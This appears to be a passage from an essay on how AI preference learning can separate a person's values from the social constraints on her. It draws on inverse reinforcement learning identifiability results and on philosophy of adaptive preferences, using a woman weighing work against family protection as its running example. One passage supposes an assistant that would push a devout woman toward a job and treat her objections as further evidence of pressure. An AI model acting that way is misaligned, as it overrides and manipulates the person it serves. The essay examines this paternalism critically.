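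A more basic difficulty is that the learner must already know the rewards. This is reasonable for a robot walking to a goal, because its developers chose the goal. For the woman, the learner would have to know how much she wants to work, which is what the developers were trying to find out. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, so methods in this field assume observable rewards to get a single answer.

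Anwar and colleagues also consider only hard constraints, which rule something out completely. A soft constraint, in the survey's terms, allows some costly behaviour as long as the average cost stays below a limit. Whether the woman faces a hard constraint depends on how the developers describe her options. She can work if she accepts the penalty, and 27% of the time she does, so a hard constraint on working would contradict the data. She can't have both work and protection, but if the data record only "home" or "work", there is no hard constraint for a learner to find.

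Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, relax the requirement to know the rewards. Their method, transferable constraint learning, infers a total reward from behaviour and splits it into a task reward, which accounts for as much of the behaviour as possible, and a remainder, which is treated as a soft constraint. Developers don't have to know the task reward, but they must choose the features it may depend on. For a robot carrying an object on a tray, Jang, Song and Park let the task reward depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal. The rule against tilting the object more than 15 degrees therefore ended up in the remainder, and the robot could follow it with objects of a new shape. In simulated tests, the method succeeded up to 89.1% of the time.

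The method's conclusions about the woman would depend heavily on the choice of features. If the developers let the task reward depend only on work, the method could explain all her choices by giving work a value of −1, and it would find no constraint. If they also required the task reward to be zero or more, on the grounds that a task is something people want done, the method would infer that she is indifferent to work and faces a penalty of 1 for taking it. This is closer to the true value of 1 and penalty of 2, but the method would still predict that only half of women like her would take a job that kept their protection.

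Later work still needs assumptions like these. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns a constraint from several tasks at once but assumes the reward for each task is known. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask for next, because existing methods may need a great many demonstrations. This is practical for a robot arm, which can start again from a new position, but nobody can move a woman to another family to see what she would do there.

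*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her situation. Its method infers both the constraints that a group shares and the preferences on which its members differ. It was tested on two types of simulated traveller, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. Neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled routes, the method recovered both tastes and marked the water as forbidden. Differences in taste help to distinguish constraints from preferences. If women who love work and women who dislike it all fail to combine a job with their family's protection, a shared constraint is a better explanation than a shared dislike. But the method also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither traveller had visited them.

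The developers still decide how much evidence a constraint needs, because the method adds one only if it improves the fit by more than a threshold they set. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the method will mistake a square that the travellers "simply disliked" for a wall, and if it is too high, the method will miss real walls. They cite a usual range of 0.01 to 2, measured as the gain in average log-likelihood per route. For the woman, removing the option of work with protection from the set gains about 1.1 if the learner has the true utilities, so the method would find her constraint with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 2. If the learner's values for a and b have already fallen towards minus infinity, the gain is close to zero and the method would miss the constraint at almost any threshold.

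### A veto, gossip and shame

None of these experiments involved a social penalty. A lion on a bridge is an easy case because it is obviously not part of the traveller. Several things that might keep the woman at home are harder to classify as part of her or of her environment. Her husband might forbid her to work, her neighbours might gossip about her, or she might be ashamed of herself.

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, offer a way to compare them. They add identity, a person's sense of self, to the utility function. In their basic model, a person would gain V from an activity that her group disapproves of. Doing it costs her I_s, because it clashes with her own idea of who she is. It also costs an onlooker from the same group I_o, because it threatens the onlooker's identity. The onlooker can retaliate at a cost of c, which repairs the onlooker's loss and costs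 her L. Others deter her from the activity when

$$c < I_o \quad \text{and} \quad I_s < V < I_s + L$$

The onlooker then has reason to retaliate, and she would go ahead if it weren't for the retaliation. If V is less than I_s, she holds back whatever the onlooker does. If V is greater than I_s + L, she goes ahead despite the consequences.

Suppose two women both have a V of 2 and an L of 3, but I_s is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Both stay at home. Akerlof and Kranton consider a tax on retaliation that is high enough to make onlookers stop retaliating. The first woman would then go to work, but the second would still stay at home. A learner that treated L as part of the environment and I_s as part of the person would predict this correctly.

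On this account, the husband's veto looks like L and her own shame looks like I_s. Gossip can be either. If it means nobody will marry her daughter, it is a penalty that other people impose. But Akerlof and Kranton also allow a person's identity to depend on how others interpret her actions, so gossip can also hurt because she sees herself through her neighbours' eyes. That hurt might remain even if the neighbours kept quiet, as long as she knew what they thought.

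The veto is less clear-cut than it seems, because a wife may take her husband's feelings into account without any threat from him. *On Her Own Account* (Field, Pande and colleagues, 2019) includes this in a model of women's work in rural Madhya Pradesh, India. In the model, a wife's work can make both spouses worse off, through their own beliefs about what women should do and through the disapproval they expect from the community. How much weight she gives to the effect on him depends on her bargaining power. More bargaining power could bring her into work if the effect on him was holding her back, but not if her own norms opposed it.

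Their survey suggests that all these motives are common. In the average village cluster, 23% of women and 34% of men agreed that women cannot go out to work. Women expected 39% of people in their community to speak badly of a woman who worked, and men expected 56% to consider a husband a bad provider if his wife worked. About 70% of women said their husband was the main decision-maker about their work.

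Field and colleagues argue that people overestimate the community's opposition. The survey questions about beliefs and about expected disapproval differ, so the gap between the answers doesn't measure the error exactly. The error still matters in practice because the woman responds to the gossip she expects. A learner that included only the actual gossip in its model of her environment would have to attribute the rest of her reluctance to her values.

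A woman's belief that wives should stay at home is a value in a model of her but a constraint in a model of her neighbour, so developers can't sort the norm into one category for a whole village. No policy can satisfy everyone either, because, as Akerlof and Kranton point out, it is impossible to protect people from the distress that someone else's choice causes them and also protect that person from their response.

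### Treating a conviction as a constraint

Shame is the hardest of these to classify. Akerlof and Kranton quote a partner in an American law firm who said that to be a lawyer she had "squeezed the female part of me into a box". She did the job despite the loss to her identity. One woman in her position might see such feelings as an obstacle and be glad to lose them, while another might see them as her conscience. The test for a bargain can't settle which it is. Somebody could offer the woman a job that lets her keep her family's protection, but nobody could add "work without feeling that it is wrong" to her options without changing her.

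This gives the modeller a good deal of power. Consider a devout woman who would gain 2 from a job but believes that God wants her at home, and would lose 5 by acting against that belief. Working would leave her 3 worse off, so she stays at home and says that this is right. A modeller who regards her belief as a product of religious pressure enters the 5 as a penalty in her environment. The learner then infers, correctly given that model, that she values outside work at +2. An assistant that acted on this figure would encourage her to get a job, and it could treat her objections as more evidence of the pressure.

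That is paternalism, because it reinterprets her choice for her own good. It is also hard to spot, because the modeller had already overruled her indirectly when deciding where to put the 5. Her behaviour can't reveal the mistake, because only the total cost affects what she does now, so both versions of the model predict that she will stay at home.

Anwar and colleagues describe a user's preferences, in their setting, as "constraints imposed by an expert on itself". A learner built on that idea would mark the job as forbidden both for the devout woman and for a woman whose husband has locked the door, with no basis for distinguishing them. In transferable constraint learning, developers decide what counts as a constraint when they choose the task features, though that choice can look like a technical detail.

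Leaving everything in the woman's utilities would make a wife whose husband forbids her to work appear to dislike work. A better default is to treat a social cost as part of the environment only if other people impose it and the woman describes it as an obstacle. Her husband's veto and the loss of protection would usually qualify, but her religious conviction would not. Shame would count among her values unless she said she wanted to be rid of it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the human. An assistant could similarly ask the woman what would happen if she took a job.

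This default will miss some real constraints, for example when a woman has never considered working without her husband's permission. But that mistake is easier to correct. If she later says she wants to work, the system can accept what she says, whereas a system that has reclassified her convictions as pressure already has a reason to discount it.

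## Why choices from one situation cannot separate limits from values

Even a learner that lists a woman's options correctly can't tell from her choices in one situation how much she wants to work. In the earlier example, she stayed home 73% of the time, which fits both the true values (a = 1 for work and b = 2 for protection) and a = −1 and b = 0.

With the first pair, the woman wants a job but would lose something she values twice as much. With the second, she dislikes work and doesn't care about protection. These two women would behave differently only under other conditions.

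| Her options | If a = 1, b = 2 | If a = −1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Home with protection, or work without it | 27% work | 27% work |
| Home with protection, or work with it | 73% work | 27% work |
| Home without protection, or work without it | 73% work | 27% work |

Collecting more choices of the first kind would not help. A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited amount of the available data would single out one answer. Ten million choices between home with protection and work without it would measure the 73% very precisely, but every pair with b − a = 1 would still fit. Developers can still make the software pick a pair, usually by adding a weak penalty on large values. Here that gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which predicts that 38% of such women would take a job that kept their protection, when the true figure is 73%.

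*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model fitted to people's past decisions can fail when a government changes its policy, because people then decide differently. To predict what they will do, a forecaster has to know what they were trying to achieve.

### How a limit resembles a dislike

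Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They consider an agent that maximises its reward while keeping certain costs below a limit on average. Let μ be a pattern of behaviour, meaning how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Let r be the rewards and f(μ) a term that makes the agent's choices noisy, as in the noisy-choice model. If 𝓜 contains every possible pattern and 𝓕 only those that respect the limits, then

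$$\arg\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{F}} \; r^\top \mu - f(\mu) \;=\; \arg\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \; (r - \Psi \xi^*)^\top \mu - f(\mu)$$

The matrix Ψ lists how much each action counts towards each limit. For each limit, the multiplier ξ* is the rate at which the agent's best attainable total would rise if the limit were slightly looser. It is zero for a limit that makes no difference to the agent.

An agent that obeys the limits behaves identically to an agent that has no limits but gets less reward from the restricted actions. A learner can therefore describe the same person as wanting something she can't have or as not wanting it very much. Both descriptions predict her choices correctly until the limits change.

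The equivalence requires that the agent can stay within the limits with some room to spare and has a single best pattern of behaviour. Noise guarantees the second condition. Without noise, the equivalence can fail. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and a rule caps the better one at three-quarters of all choices. The penalty that replaces the cap is then exactly 1, which reduces the better action's reward to 0. The agent on the right becomes indifferent between the actions and might well break the cap.

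Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a noisy example with actions worth 0 and 2. Without a cap, the agent chooses the better action 88% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. With a cap of three-quarters, it chooses that action 75% of the time. The agent could be a wife whose husband lets her work in at most three months out of four. A learner that doesn't know about the cap infers the gap in reward that would produce a 75% share, which is ln 3, or about 1.1. This is about 0.9 too low because the learner ignores the cap. If the husband drops his condition, the learner will still predict that she works in 75% of months, but she will work in 88%.

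A learner that knows about the cap can't recover the true gap of 2 either. Any gap of 1.1 or more would take her up to the cap, so she might like work moderately or love it. With a gap of 5, she would work in 99% of months if she were free to. The learner can only narrow the gap to a range, but that range contains the true value, whereas ignoring the cap gives a precise estimate that is too low. The range is more useful because it shows developers that they don't know how she would respond to more freedom.

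The amount a cap effectively subtracts from the value of work also depends on what the person wants. If better wages raised the value of work from 2 to 3, the cap would still hold her to working in 75% of months, and the amount subtracted would rise from 0.9 to 1.9. A learner that had treated the cap as part of her values, and so recorded a gap of 1.1, would raise the gap to 2.1 and predict that she works in 89% of months. Mistaking a limit for a value can therefore cause errors even while the limit stays in place.

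### What a learner must know before values carry over

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a strict test of whether developers can rely on a learned reward under new conditions. Every reward consistent with the observed behaviour must lead to the same behaviour under those conditions. They prove that a learner can pass this test for every possible setting of the limits, and for small changes in what actions lead to, if and only if the observed behaviour determines the true reward except for a constant amount that could be added to every reward.

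Knowing that b − a = 1 does not determine the woman's values up to a constant. Lowering a and b by 2 each leaves their difference at 1 but changes the options' values by different amounts. Home with protection and work without it each lose 2, work with protection loses 4 because it includes both goods, and home without protection loses nothing. The learner is therefore most uncertain about work with protection, the option that matters most.

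The theorem requires the two conditions for the equivalence and two more. The person's behaviour must be optimal for some reward that the learner considers, and her choices must be noisy enough that she occasionally takes every action. The last condition is doubtful for people. In some villages no wife takes a job, so the wives' behaviour shows only that home is better than work by at least some amount. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of this with a different form of noise, in which the agent never picks the worse action, so the learner could lower that action's reward indefinitely without contradicting the data.

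If the learner considers every possible reward and the person can be in more than one situation, data from a single environment never pass the test. One remedy is to restrict in advance which rewards the learner considers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tried this on a grid of 36 squares, with rewards on two of them and limits on how often the agent could enter two areas. They gave each learner the agent's exact behaviour, so none of the errors came from a lack of data. A learner that knew the limits, and knew that only squares on the edge could carry rewards, recovered the rewards almost perfectly. Another learner ignored the limits and considered rewards on every square. It lost only 0.01 in value while the limits remained but 0.59 after the researchers lifted them. Its good performance under the limits was therefore no evidence that it had learned the right rewards.

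Such a restriction works only if no reward the learner considers could be mistaken for the penalty a limit imposes. This condition is hard to meet in the woman's case, because the penalty and any dislike of work both count against working. To meet it, the developers would have to leave her taste for work out of the model, even though that is what they want to learn.

### Observing the same values under different limits

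The better remedy is to observe people with the same values under different conditions. Suppose the learner also sees women whose families protect them whether or not they work, and 73% of these women take jobs. Then a = 1, and b = 2 because b is 1 higher than a. The learner could instead observe women who have no protection to lose, provided that a job is worth the same to women with and without protection.

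Cao and colleagues prove this for problems in which choices have lasting effects. A person's choice then depends on what an action gives her now and on where it leads, and her behaviour mixes the two. For any guess v(s) about how good it is to be in each situation s, exactly one reward reproduces her behaviour:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

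Here π(a | s) is how often she takes action a in situation s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that this leads to situation s′. The discount factor γ measures how much she cares about the future, and λ measures how noisy her choices are. Even if the learner knows all of these exactly, it can still choose any v.

Suppose a wife is either protected or unprotected, and can stay home or work in either situation. A learner has to find four rewards, but her behaviour gives only two independent numbers, the share of the time she works in each situation. This leaves the values of the two situations, v(protected) and v(unprotected), undetermined. Adding the same amount to both makes no practical difference, so the learner is missing only how much better it is to be protected. It needs this number to tell whether she is avoiding work or avoiding the loss of protection.

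Behaviour from a second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues show that if two people's actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes, either their behaviour determines a shared reward up to a constant, or no single reward fits both people. A difference in how much they care about the future can also be enough.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a condition that developers can check. With n situations and m actions, the two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

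$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

Each T is a table of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another after a given action, and I is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of independent equations that the two environments provide.

In the wife's example with two situations, the rank must be 3. Suppose that in one village a wife who works loses her protection for good, and in another nothing she does affects it. The rank for this pair is 3, so the learner can work out how much protection is worth from behaviour in the two villages. If both villages are of the first kind, the rank is only 2, however many women the learner observes.

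Predicting how someone will behave in one new environment can take less data than learning everything they value. Rolland and colleagues show that observing someone in two environments is enough to predict their behaviour in a third whenever observing them there would add nothing to what the learner knows about the reward. Developers who only want to know what wives would do with guaranteed protection therefore need only enough data to predict that.

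A difference between environments can satisfy the rank condition and still be too small to help in practice. Suppose the second village withdraws protection from 95% of working wives instead of all of them. Then 71% of the women there will stay home if they want to work, and 73% will if they dislike work. With a sample of 100 women, the standard error is over 4 percentage points, which is too large to tell the two cases apart.

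Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more extreme example. In both of their environments, the agent's actions barely affect what happens next, so it acts almost at random whatever it wants. The environments satisfy the rank condition, yet the opposite of the true reward fits the behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. They propose measuring the difference between two environments by the angles between the sets of reward changes that behaviour in each would fail to reveal. If the difference is large enough, a reward learned from the two will work in any third. They also show that a reward learned in one environment can be reliable in others very close to it. This would cover a neighbouring village with nearly the same penalty, but not a village without the penalty.

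All these methods require the learner to know what happens to wives who work. Rolland and colleagues show that the learner can use estimates if they are accurate enough, but halving the error takes about four times as many observations. Where the penalty is severe, few wives work, so there are few cases to observe. The learner also has to account for wives who expect a harsher penalty than they would face.

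### Choosing which situations to observe

Some researchers let the learner pick the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) first separate harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Some pairs of rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, as when one counts in dollars and the other in cents, so nobody needs to tell them apart. Other pairs fit the behaviour seen so far, but a new environment can distinguish them.

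Amin and Singh show that a learner that could create any environment would need few of them, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Their method first finds the best and worst outcomes by having the person choose between pairs. For each other outcome, it then has the person choose between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent.

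For the woman with a = 1 and b = 2, the best outcome is a job with protection, worth 3, and the worst is having neither, worth 0. Home with protection is worth 2, so she should give it up for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes if the chance of the job with protection is more than two-thirds. If a = −1 and b = 0, she would refuse that gamble at any odds. Offering her the gamble once, with a 90% chance of the job with protection, would therefore show which reading is right.

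A researcher could not ethically stake a woman's family protection on a gamble. Amin and Singh themselves consider it unrealistic for a learner to fully control an agent's environment, so they also study a learner that picks from a fixed list of environments. Each time, this learner chooses the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards, and they prove that this strategy is close to the best possible. In their test, the learner could add walls to a 10×10 grid where the largest reward was 10. The best estimate from any single layout was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

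*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) updates this approach for agents with noisy choices. The method estimates which environment on the list would add the most information about the reward, then uses that environment for the next demonstration. In one test with 100 random mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100.

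The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the remaining squares. Similarly, women's choices in a village with no paid work for anyone could still show how they rank the other things in their lives.

Villin and colleagues also prove that part of the method's error in a new environment does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments can reveal. For an AI system that learns from its users, the listed environments are the places where those users live. If wives in all of those places lose their protection when they work, more data of the same kind will not show how much they want to work.

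Collecting different kinds of feedback does not by itself remove this limit. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats each piece of feedback as narrowing the range of possible rewards, and finds that how an environment works determines how feedback there can narrow it. Developers therefore have good reason to reach people in different circumstances before collecting more labels from the people they already have. They would also have to record those circumstances, which standard preference datasets leave out.

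### When values differ along with the limits

Comparing choices across several environments can separate limits from values only if the people in those environments have the same values. This is easy to ensure for a simulated robot but harder for villages. A village may tolerate working wives because the people there, including the wives, think more highly of paid work than people in other villages do.

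Suppose that wives in a strict village dislike work, with a = −1 and b = 0, and that wives in a lenient village enjoy it, with a = 1. Then 73% of wives stay home in the strict village, and 73% work in the lenient one, where protection is guaranteed. A learner that assumes wives in both villages have the same values will infer that a = 1 and b = 2. It will predict that 73% of wives in the strict village would take a job that kept their protection, when only 27% would.

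These data would not reveal the mistake, because the learner can always fit two observations with two unknown values. A third observation could reveal it. If some women in the strict village have no protection to lose, the learner would predict that 73% of them work, when only 27% do. No single pair of values fits all three groups, so the developers would know that one of their assumptions was wrong, but not which one. Women without protection may also need the wages more, which would make a job worth more to them than to their neighbours.

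A field experiment that widens options for randomly chosen women comes closer to meeting the assumption, since the two groups should start with similar values on average. Rolland and colleagues suggest instead observing one person as her environment changes. This removes differences between people but requires her values to stay the same over time. A woman may need months to learn that her family really will protect her, and by then her new life may have begun to change what she wants. A learner that measures too early mistakes her caution for a dislike of work, while measuring too late may record values she acquired from the job.

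The method of Shah and colleagues instead assumes that the people observed share constraints and differ in preferences. That may suit women in the same village, while the methods that compare environments suit people who share values but live under different rules. If both values and constraints can vary freely from person to person, choices alone can't separate them. Developers have to decide which to hold fixed and justify that decision with evidence about the people concerned.

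People also don't choose exactly as the noisy-choice model assumes. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge this and extend their results to other forms of noise, but leave open whether any of them describes real people better. Villin and colleagues show that the extra error grows in proportion to how far a person's behaviour is from optimal. The extra error should therefore be small for occasional slips, but it could be large for a wife who has never considered working, because her behaviour could be far from optimal in the same direction every day.

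### Rules that one person cannot change

Rolland and colleagues also prove that a person's behaviour can't determine her full reward if some feature of the world changes independently of her actions and of everything else. For example, a farmer's decisions show what she does when it rains but not how much she likes rain, because she can't affect the weather. This result, which bears directly on endorsements, holds even if the learner observes any number of people like her in any number of environments.

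One woman's decision to work or stay home has almost no effect on whether her village penalises working wives. By comparing villages, a learner might discover that she would take a job if the penalty didn't apply to her. But it couldn't infer from such choices whether she wants the village to abolish the penalty, because she might want an exemption for herself and still want the rule to bind everyone else.

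This gap matters little if the aim is to predict what she will do. In one simulation, Rolland and colleagues placed agents on grids where the wind blew them off course. The learner never recovered the full reward, but after observing four agents under different winds, it could predict the best behaviour under new ones. That could be enough for an assistant that advises one woman about one job.

An assistant that reports whether women support the rule, or advises a government on whether to repeal it, needs evidence of what women think of the rule itself. Their choices between home and work can't provide that, so the assistant would need other evidence, such as how women vote or what they say when asked.

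## Asking what people would choose with more options

A woman's choice between home and work doesn't show how she ranks the options she lacks. The second approach is to ask her about those options, or estimate her answer, and use that counterfactual preference to guide the system. The argument for this approach has five steps.

1. One outcome is better for a person than another if she prefers it, meaning that she would choose it if she could have either and knew the relevant facts.
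2. When she takes the best option in a limited set, she shows only that she ranks it above the others in that set.
3. A woman who accepts a bargain may therefore prefer an option she lacks.
4. An AI system should do what is better for the people it serves.
5. If she does prefer an option she lacks, that preference should guide the system, even though she now endorses the bargain.

The second step is hard to dispute, but the first is a contested theory of what is good for people. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "guide" could mean that the system helps her get the option or that it acts as though she already had it. The argument supports the first reading much better.

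### Baber's defence of preference satisfaction

The philosopher H. E. Baber defends the first three steps in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017). Baber answers critics who say that deprived women can come to prefer their deprivation, so satisfying their preferences would leave them deprived. These critics include Serene Khader, who defines adaptive preferences by their conflict with basic flourishing, and Martha Nussbaum, who bases policy on a list of central human capabilities.

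Baber thinks they confuse preferences with desires. A desire, as they describe it, is a felt craving for something. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given adequate information, and a person can have it without feeling anything. Someone who studies Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer Sanskrit without knowing it. Baber has dieted long enough to stop craving cheese, but she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight, so she still prefers it to tofu.

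She applies this to women whom Nussbaum met in India. One of them, Jayamma, hauled bricks at a kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, reports that Jayamma did not protest and seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. Baber gives her this ranking:

1. A better job, without frustration
2. Her present job, without frustration
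3. Her present job, with frustration

Jayamma can't get a better job, so she works at the kiln and avoids brooding about it. She doesn't prefer the kiln to a better job, just as the woman in the running example doesn't prefer staying at home to a job that would let her keep her family's protection.

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Baber argues that she would have preferred a home without beatings, but preferred even a home with them to destitution, which she thought was her only alternative. When her own family unexpectedly took her back, she left him. In Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met malnourished women who had not protested about their lack of clean water until a government programme came to their village. In Baber's view, the women had always preferred clean water, and the programme gave them reason to think they could get it.

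Only Jayamma's case, though, is clearly a bargain. Vasanti was wrong about her options, so learning the truth was enough to change her choice, and the women in Andhra Pradesh seem to have lacked information as well as water. Baber's examples are stronger evidence that people choose differently when they are better informed than that they would choose differently if given new options.

Baber concludes that satisfying preferences requires giving people more options. She recommends money and public goods, such as roads, electricity and policing, over programmes to change how women think. Her view answers Nussbaum's objection that a preference-based view cannot criticise unjust institutions. If Jayamma prefers fair pay, an institution that denies it to her fails to satisfy her preferences, even if she has never complained.

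Nussbaum's second objection is harder to meet. She argues that any acceptable procedure for correcting preferences will be so full of values that it "collapses, in effect, into a substantive good approach", which starts from a view of what is good for people. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and which options to consider. A developer who asks only what wives would do if they could take jobs has already decided that jobs matter more than, say, a larger allowance from their husbands. Letting women name the options they want would reduce this problem, but they can't name options they have never heard of.

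Baber criticises Nussbaum for speculating about how Jayamma sees herself without having discussed it with her. But Baber also makes an inference in claiming that Jayamma would "jump at" a better job. That inference is safe, since nearly everyone would like lighter work for more money. Inferring that a particular wife would like to work outside the home would be much less safe.

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. Bank employees held hostage in Stockholm in 1973 grew attached to their captors, and one, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister to let her leave with them. Baber also allows that some fully informed women may prefer a code that subordinates them. She thinks both kinds of case are rare, because the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options once they believed they could have them. A few stories Nussbaum chose for another purpose can't establish how rare such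 cases are, so an AI system would have to find out case by case whether a person's preference is one of them.

### Four choices that define "more options"

A system can't determine what someone would choose "with more options" until somebody specifies which options to add. Baber remarks that her favourite bundle contains limitless wealth and complete idleness. If a system added every imaginable option, most people might choose something similar, and the system would learn very little about wives and work.

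The first choice is which options to add. Paying wages into an account in the woman's own name would let her keep what she earns but would not stop her family from withdrawing its protection. A guarantee of protection would prevent that, but her husband might still take her wages.

The second is what else stays the same. Suppose a job is worth 1 to her, protection is worth 2, and being among the other wives of the village is worth another 2. If she alone can take a job and keep her protection, the others will still be at home, so home is worth 4 and the job 3. Under the noisy-choice model, she then takes the job 27% of the time. If all the wives get the option and most of them go to work, the job is worth 5 and home 2, and she takes it 95% of the time. She has the same added option in both cases, and only her neighbours' choices differ. Her skills matter in the same way, since an office job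 is of little use to someone who never learned to read.

The third is how long she has lived with the options, because her answers, like her choices, may reflect caution at first and changed values later. Baber points out that people who have always had a bad deal may not immediately take up a scheme to improve their lives, because they doubt it is feasible.

The last question is who estimates what she would choose. It could be the woman herself, women like her who have already gained the option, a researcher or a language model. Women who have gained the option have an advantage because they know what changed and what did not. Nussbaum's chapter opens with a remark by Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made films with an organisation of self-employed women. She said that poor women gained the confidence to try something new when they saw others like themselves doing it.

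These choices separate a near case from a remote one:

| Choice | Wages paid into her own account | A society without the norm |
|---|---|---|
| What is added | Control of her earnings | Everything the norm now rules out or penalises |
| What stays the same | Her husband, neighbours, skills and beliefs | Very little, since her schooling and marriage would have been different too |
| How long she has had it | Weeks or months | Her whole life |
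| Who can estimate the answer | She can, and a trial can check it | Nobody can check it |

The near case concerns this woman and a change that a bank could make next month, while the remote case concerns someone with the same parents who grew up elsewhere and might have had no interest in the job, the husband or the village. A system that uses the remote case needs a theory of how upbringing forms values, and developers should not present its output as the woman's own preference.

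### When a wider life changes the person

Even a modest new option can lead to a large change if someone lives with it long enough. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they care about. L. A. Paul, who popularized the term, uses having a first child as an example.

Suppose a woman dislikes the idea of a job, so that a = −1, and is offered one that would let her keep her protection. She prefers to stay at home. If she took the job, she would come to enjoy it after five years, and a would rise to 1. She would then prefer the job by the same margin. If she stayed at home, she might grow more attached to her life there. Either way, she would later be glad of her choice, so asking what she would choose with the option gives two answers, depending on which path she had taken.

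A person's later approval is not enough to justify a change, even though she has tried the new life, because the same test would also justify captivity. The women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes in their village, such as clean water, and Nussbaum notes that they would not have chosen to go back. But Ehnmark also stood by her changed view after her captivity, and in 2009 she described it as a change in "all your values, the morals you have".

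The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo draws on transformative experience to argue that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad from another. Once she has adapted, the things she prefers may be better for her than the alternatives. But before she adapted, she had an interest in becoming someone else, and her circumstances prevented it. An observer can therefore say that she lost something without saying that her present life is bad for her.

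This seems right, and it means that an AI system should answer different questions from different standpoints. If a woman of 60 asks how to spend her remaining years, her present values should come first. If a ministry asks whether to build a secondary school for girls, the contentment of women who never had one is weak evidence against building it, because the girls have not yet formed the values they would hold as adults, with or without the school.

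### Advice for the world she lives in

The other philosophical difficulty is that, even if the woman's values never change, what she would choose with better options can be bad advice given the options she has. With a = 1 and b = 2, she would take a job that let her keep her protection. An assistant that learned this and told her to take a job today would be recommending work without protection, worth 1, over staying at home with protection, worth 2.

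Peter Railton dealt with this problem in his work on what makes something good for a person. He imagined a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. An idealised Lonnie, who knows all the facts and reasons perfectly, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The idealised Lonnie need not be thirsty himself, because Railton asks what he would want for the actual Lonnie, given the actual Lonnie's condition.

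The woman's idealised adviser would know that her family would withdraw its protection if she went out to work, and would therefore want her to stay at home for now. The adviser might also want her to save money, learn a trade, or find out whether the family would object to work she could do in the house. This advice depends on how the woman ranks options she lacks, because someone who disliked work would have no reason to prepare for it.

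If her values are fixed and she knows her situation, the adviser will agree with her about her current decision, and the counterfactual preference adds nothing. It becomes useful when she is mistaken about her options (as Vasanti was), when she could gain new ones, or when someone else is deciding whether to provide them. An assistant could tell her about an employer her family might accept, and a government could be told that wives would work if they could do so safely. Neither requires the assistant to act as if the penalty were gone.

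However, Railton's adviser does not remove the problem of transformation. Someone who had lived a much freer life might know every fact about the actual woman and still care too little about what she values, such as her mother-in-law's approval. An adviser built from the near case, with the woman's present concerns and accurate information, is less likely to undervalue those things.

### Valuing an option she might refuse

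A system may be able to detect that an option matters to someone without predicting whether she would take it. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, considers how to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer. In her example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but after a new government bans medical education, he adapts and comes to prefer farming.

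To compare two sets of options, A and B, she uses a rule from earlier work by Clemens Puppe and Yongsheng Xu:

$$A \succcurlyeq B \iff \#\big(E(A \cup B) \cap A\big) \;\ge\; \#\big(E(A \cup B) \cap B\big)$$

Here E picks out the essential options, those that add to a person's freedom, and # counts them. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if it contains at least as many essential options. Let A be {doctor, farmer} and B be {farmer}, and suppose only Bob's favourite option is essential. Before he adapts, his favourite is being a doctor, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. Afterwards his favourite is farming, so both sets score 1 and the ban appears not to have reduced his freedom.

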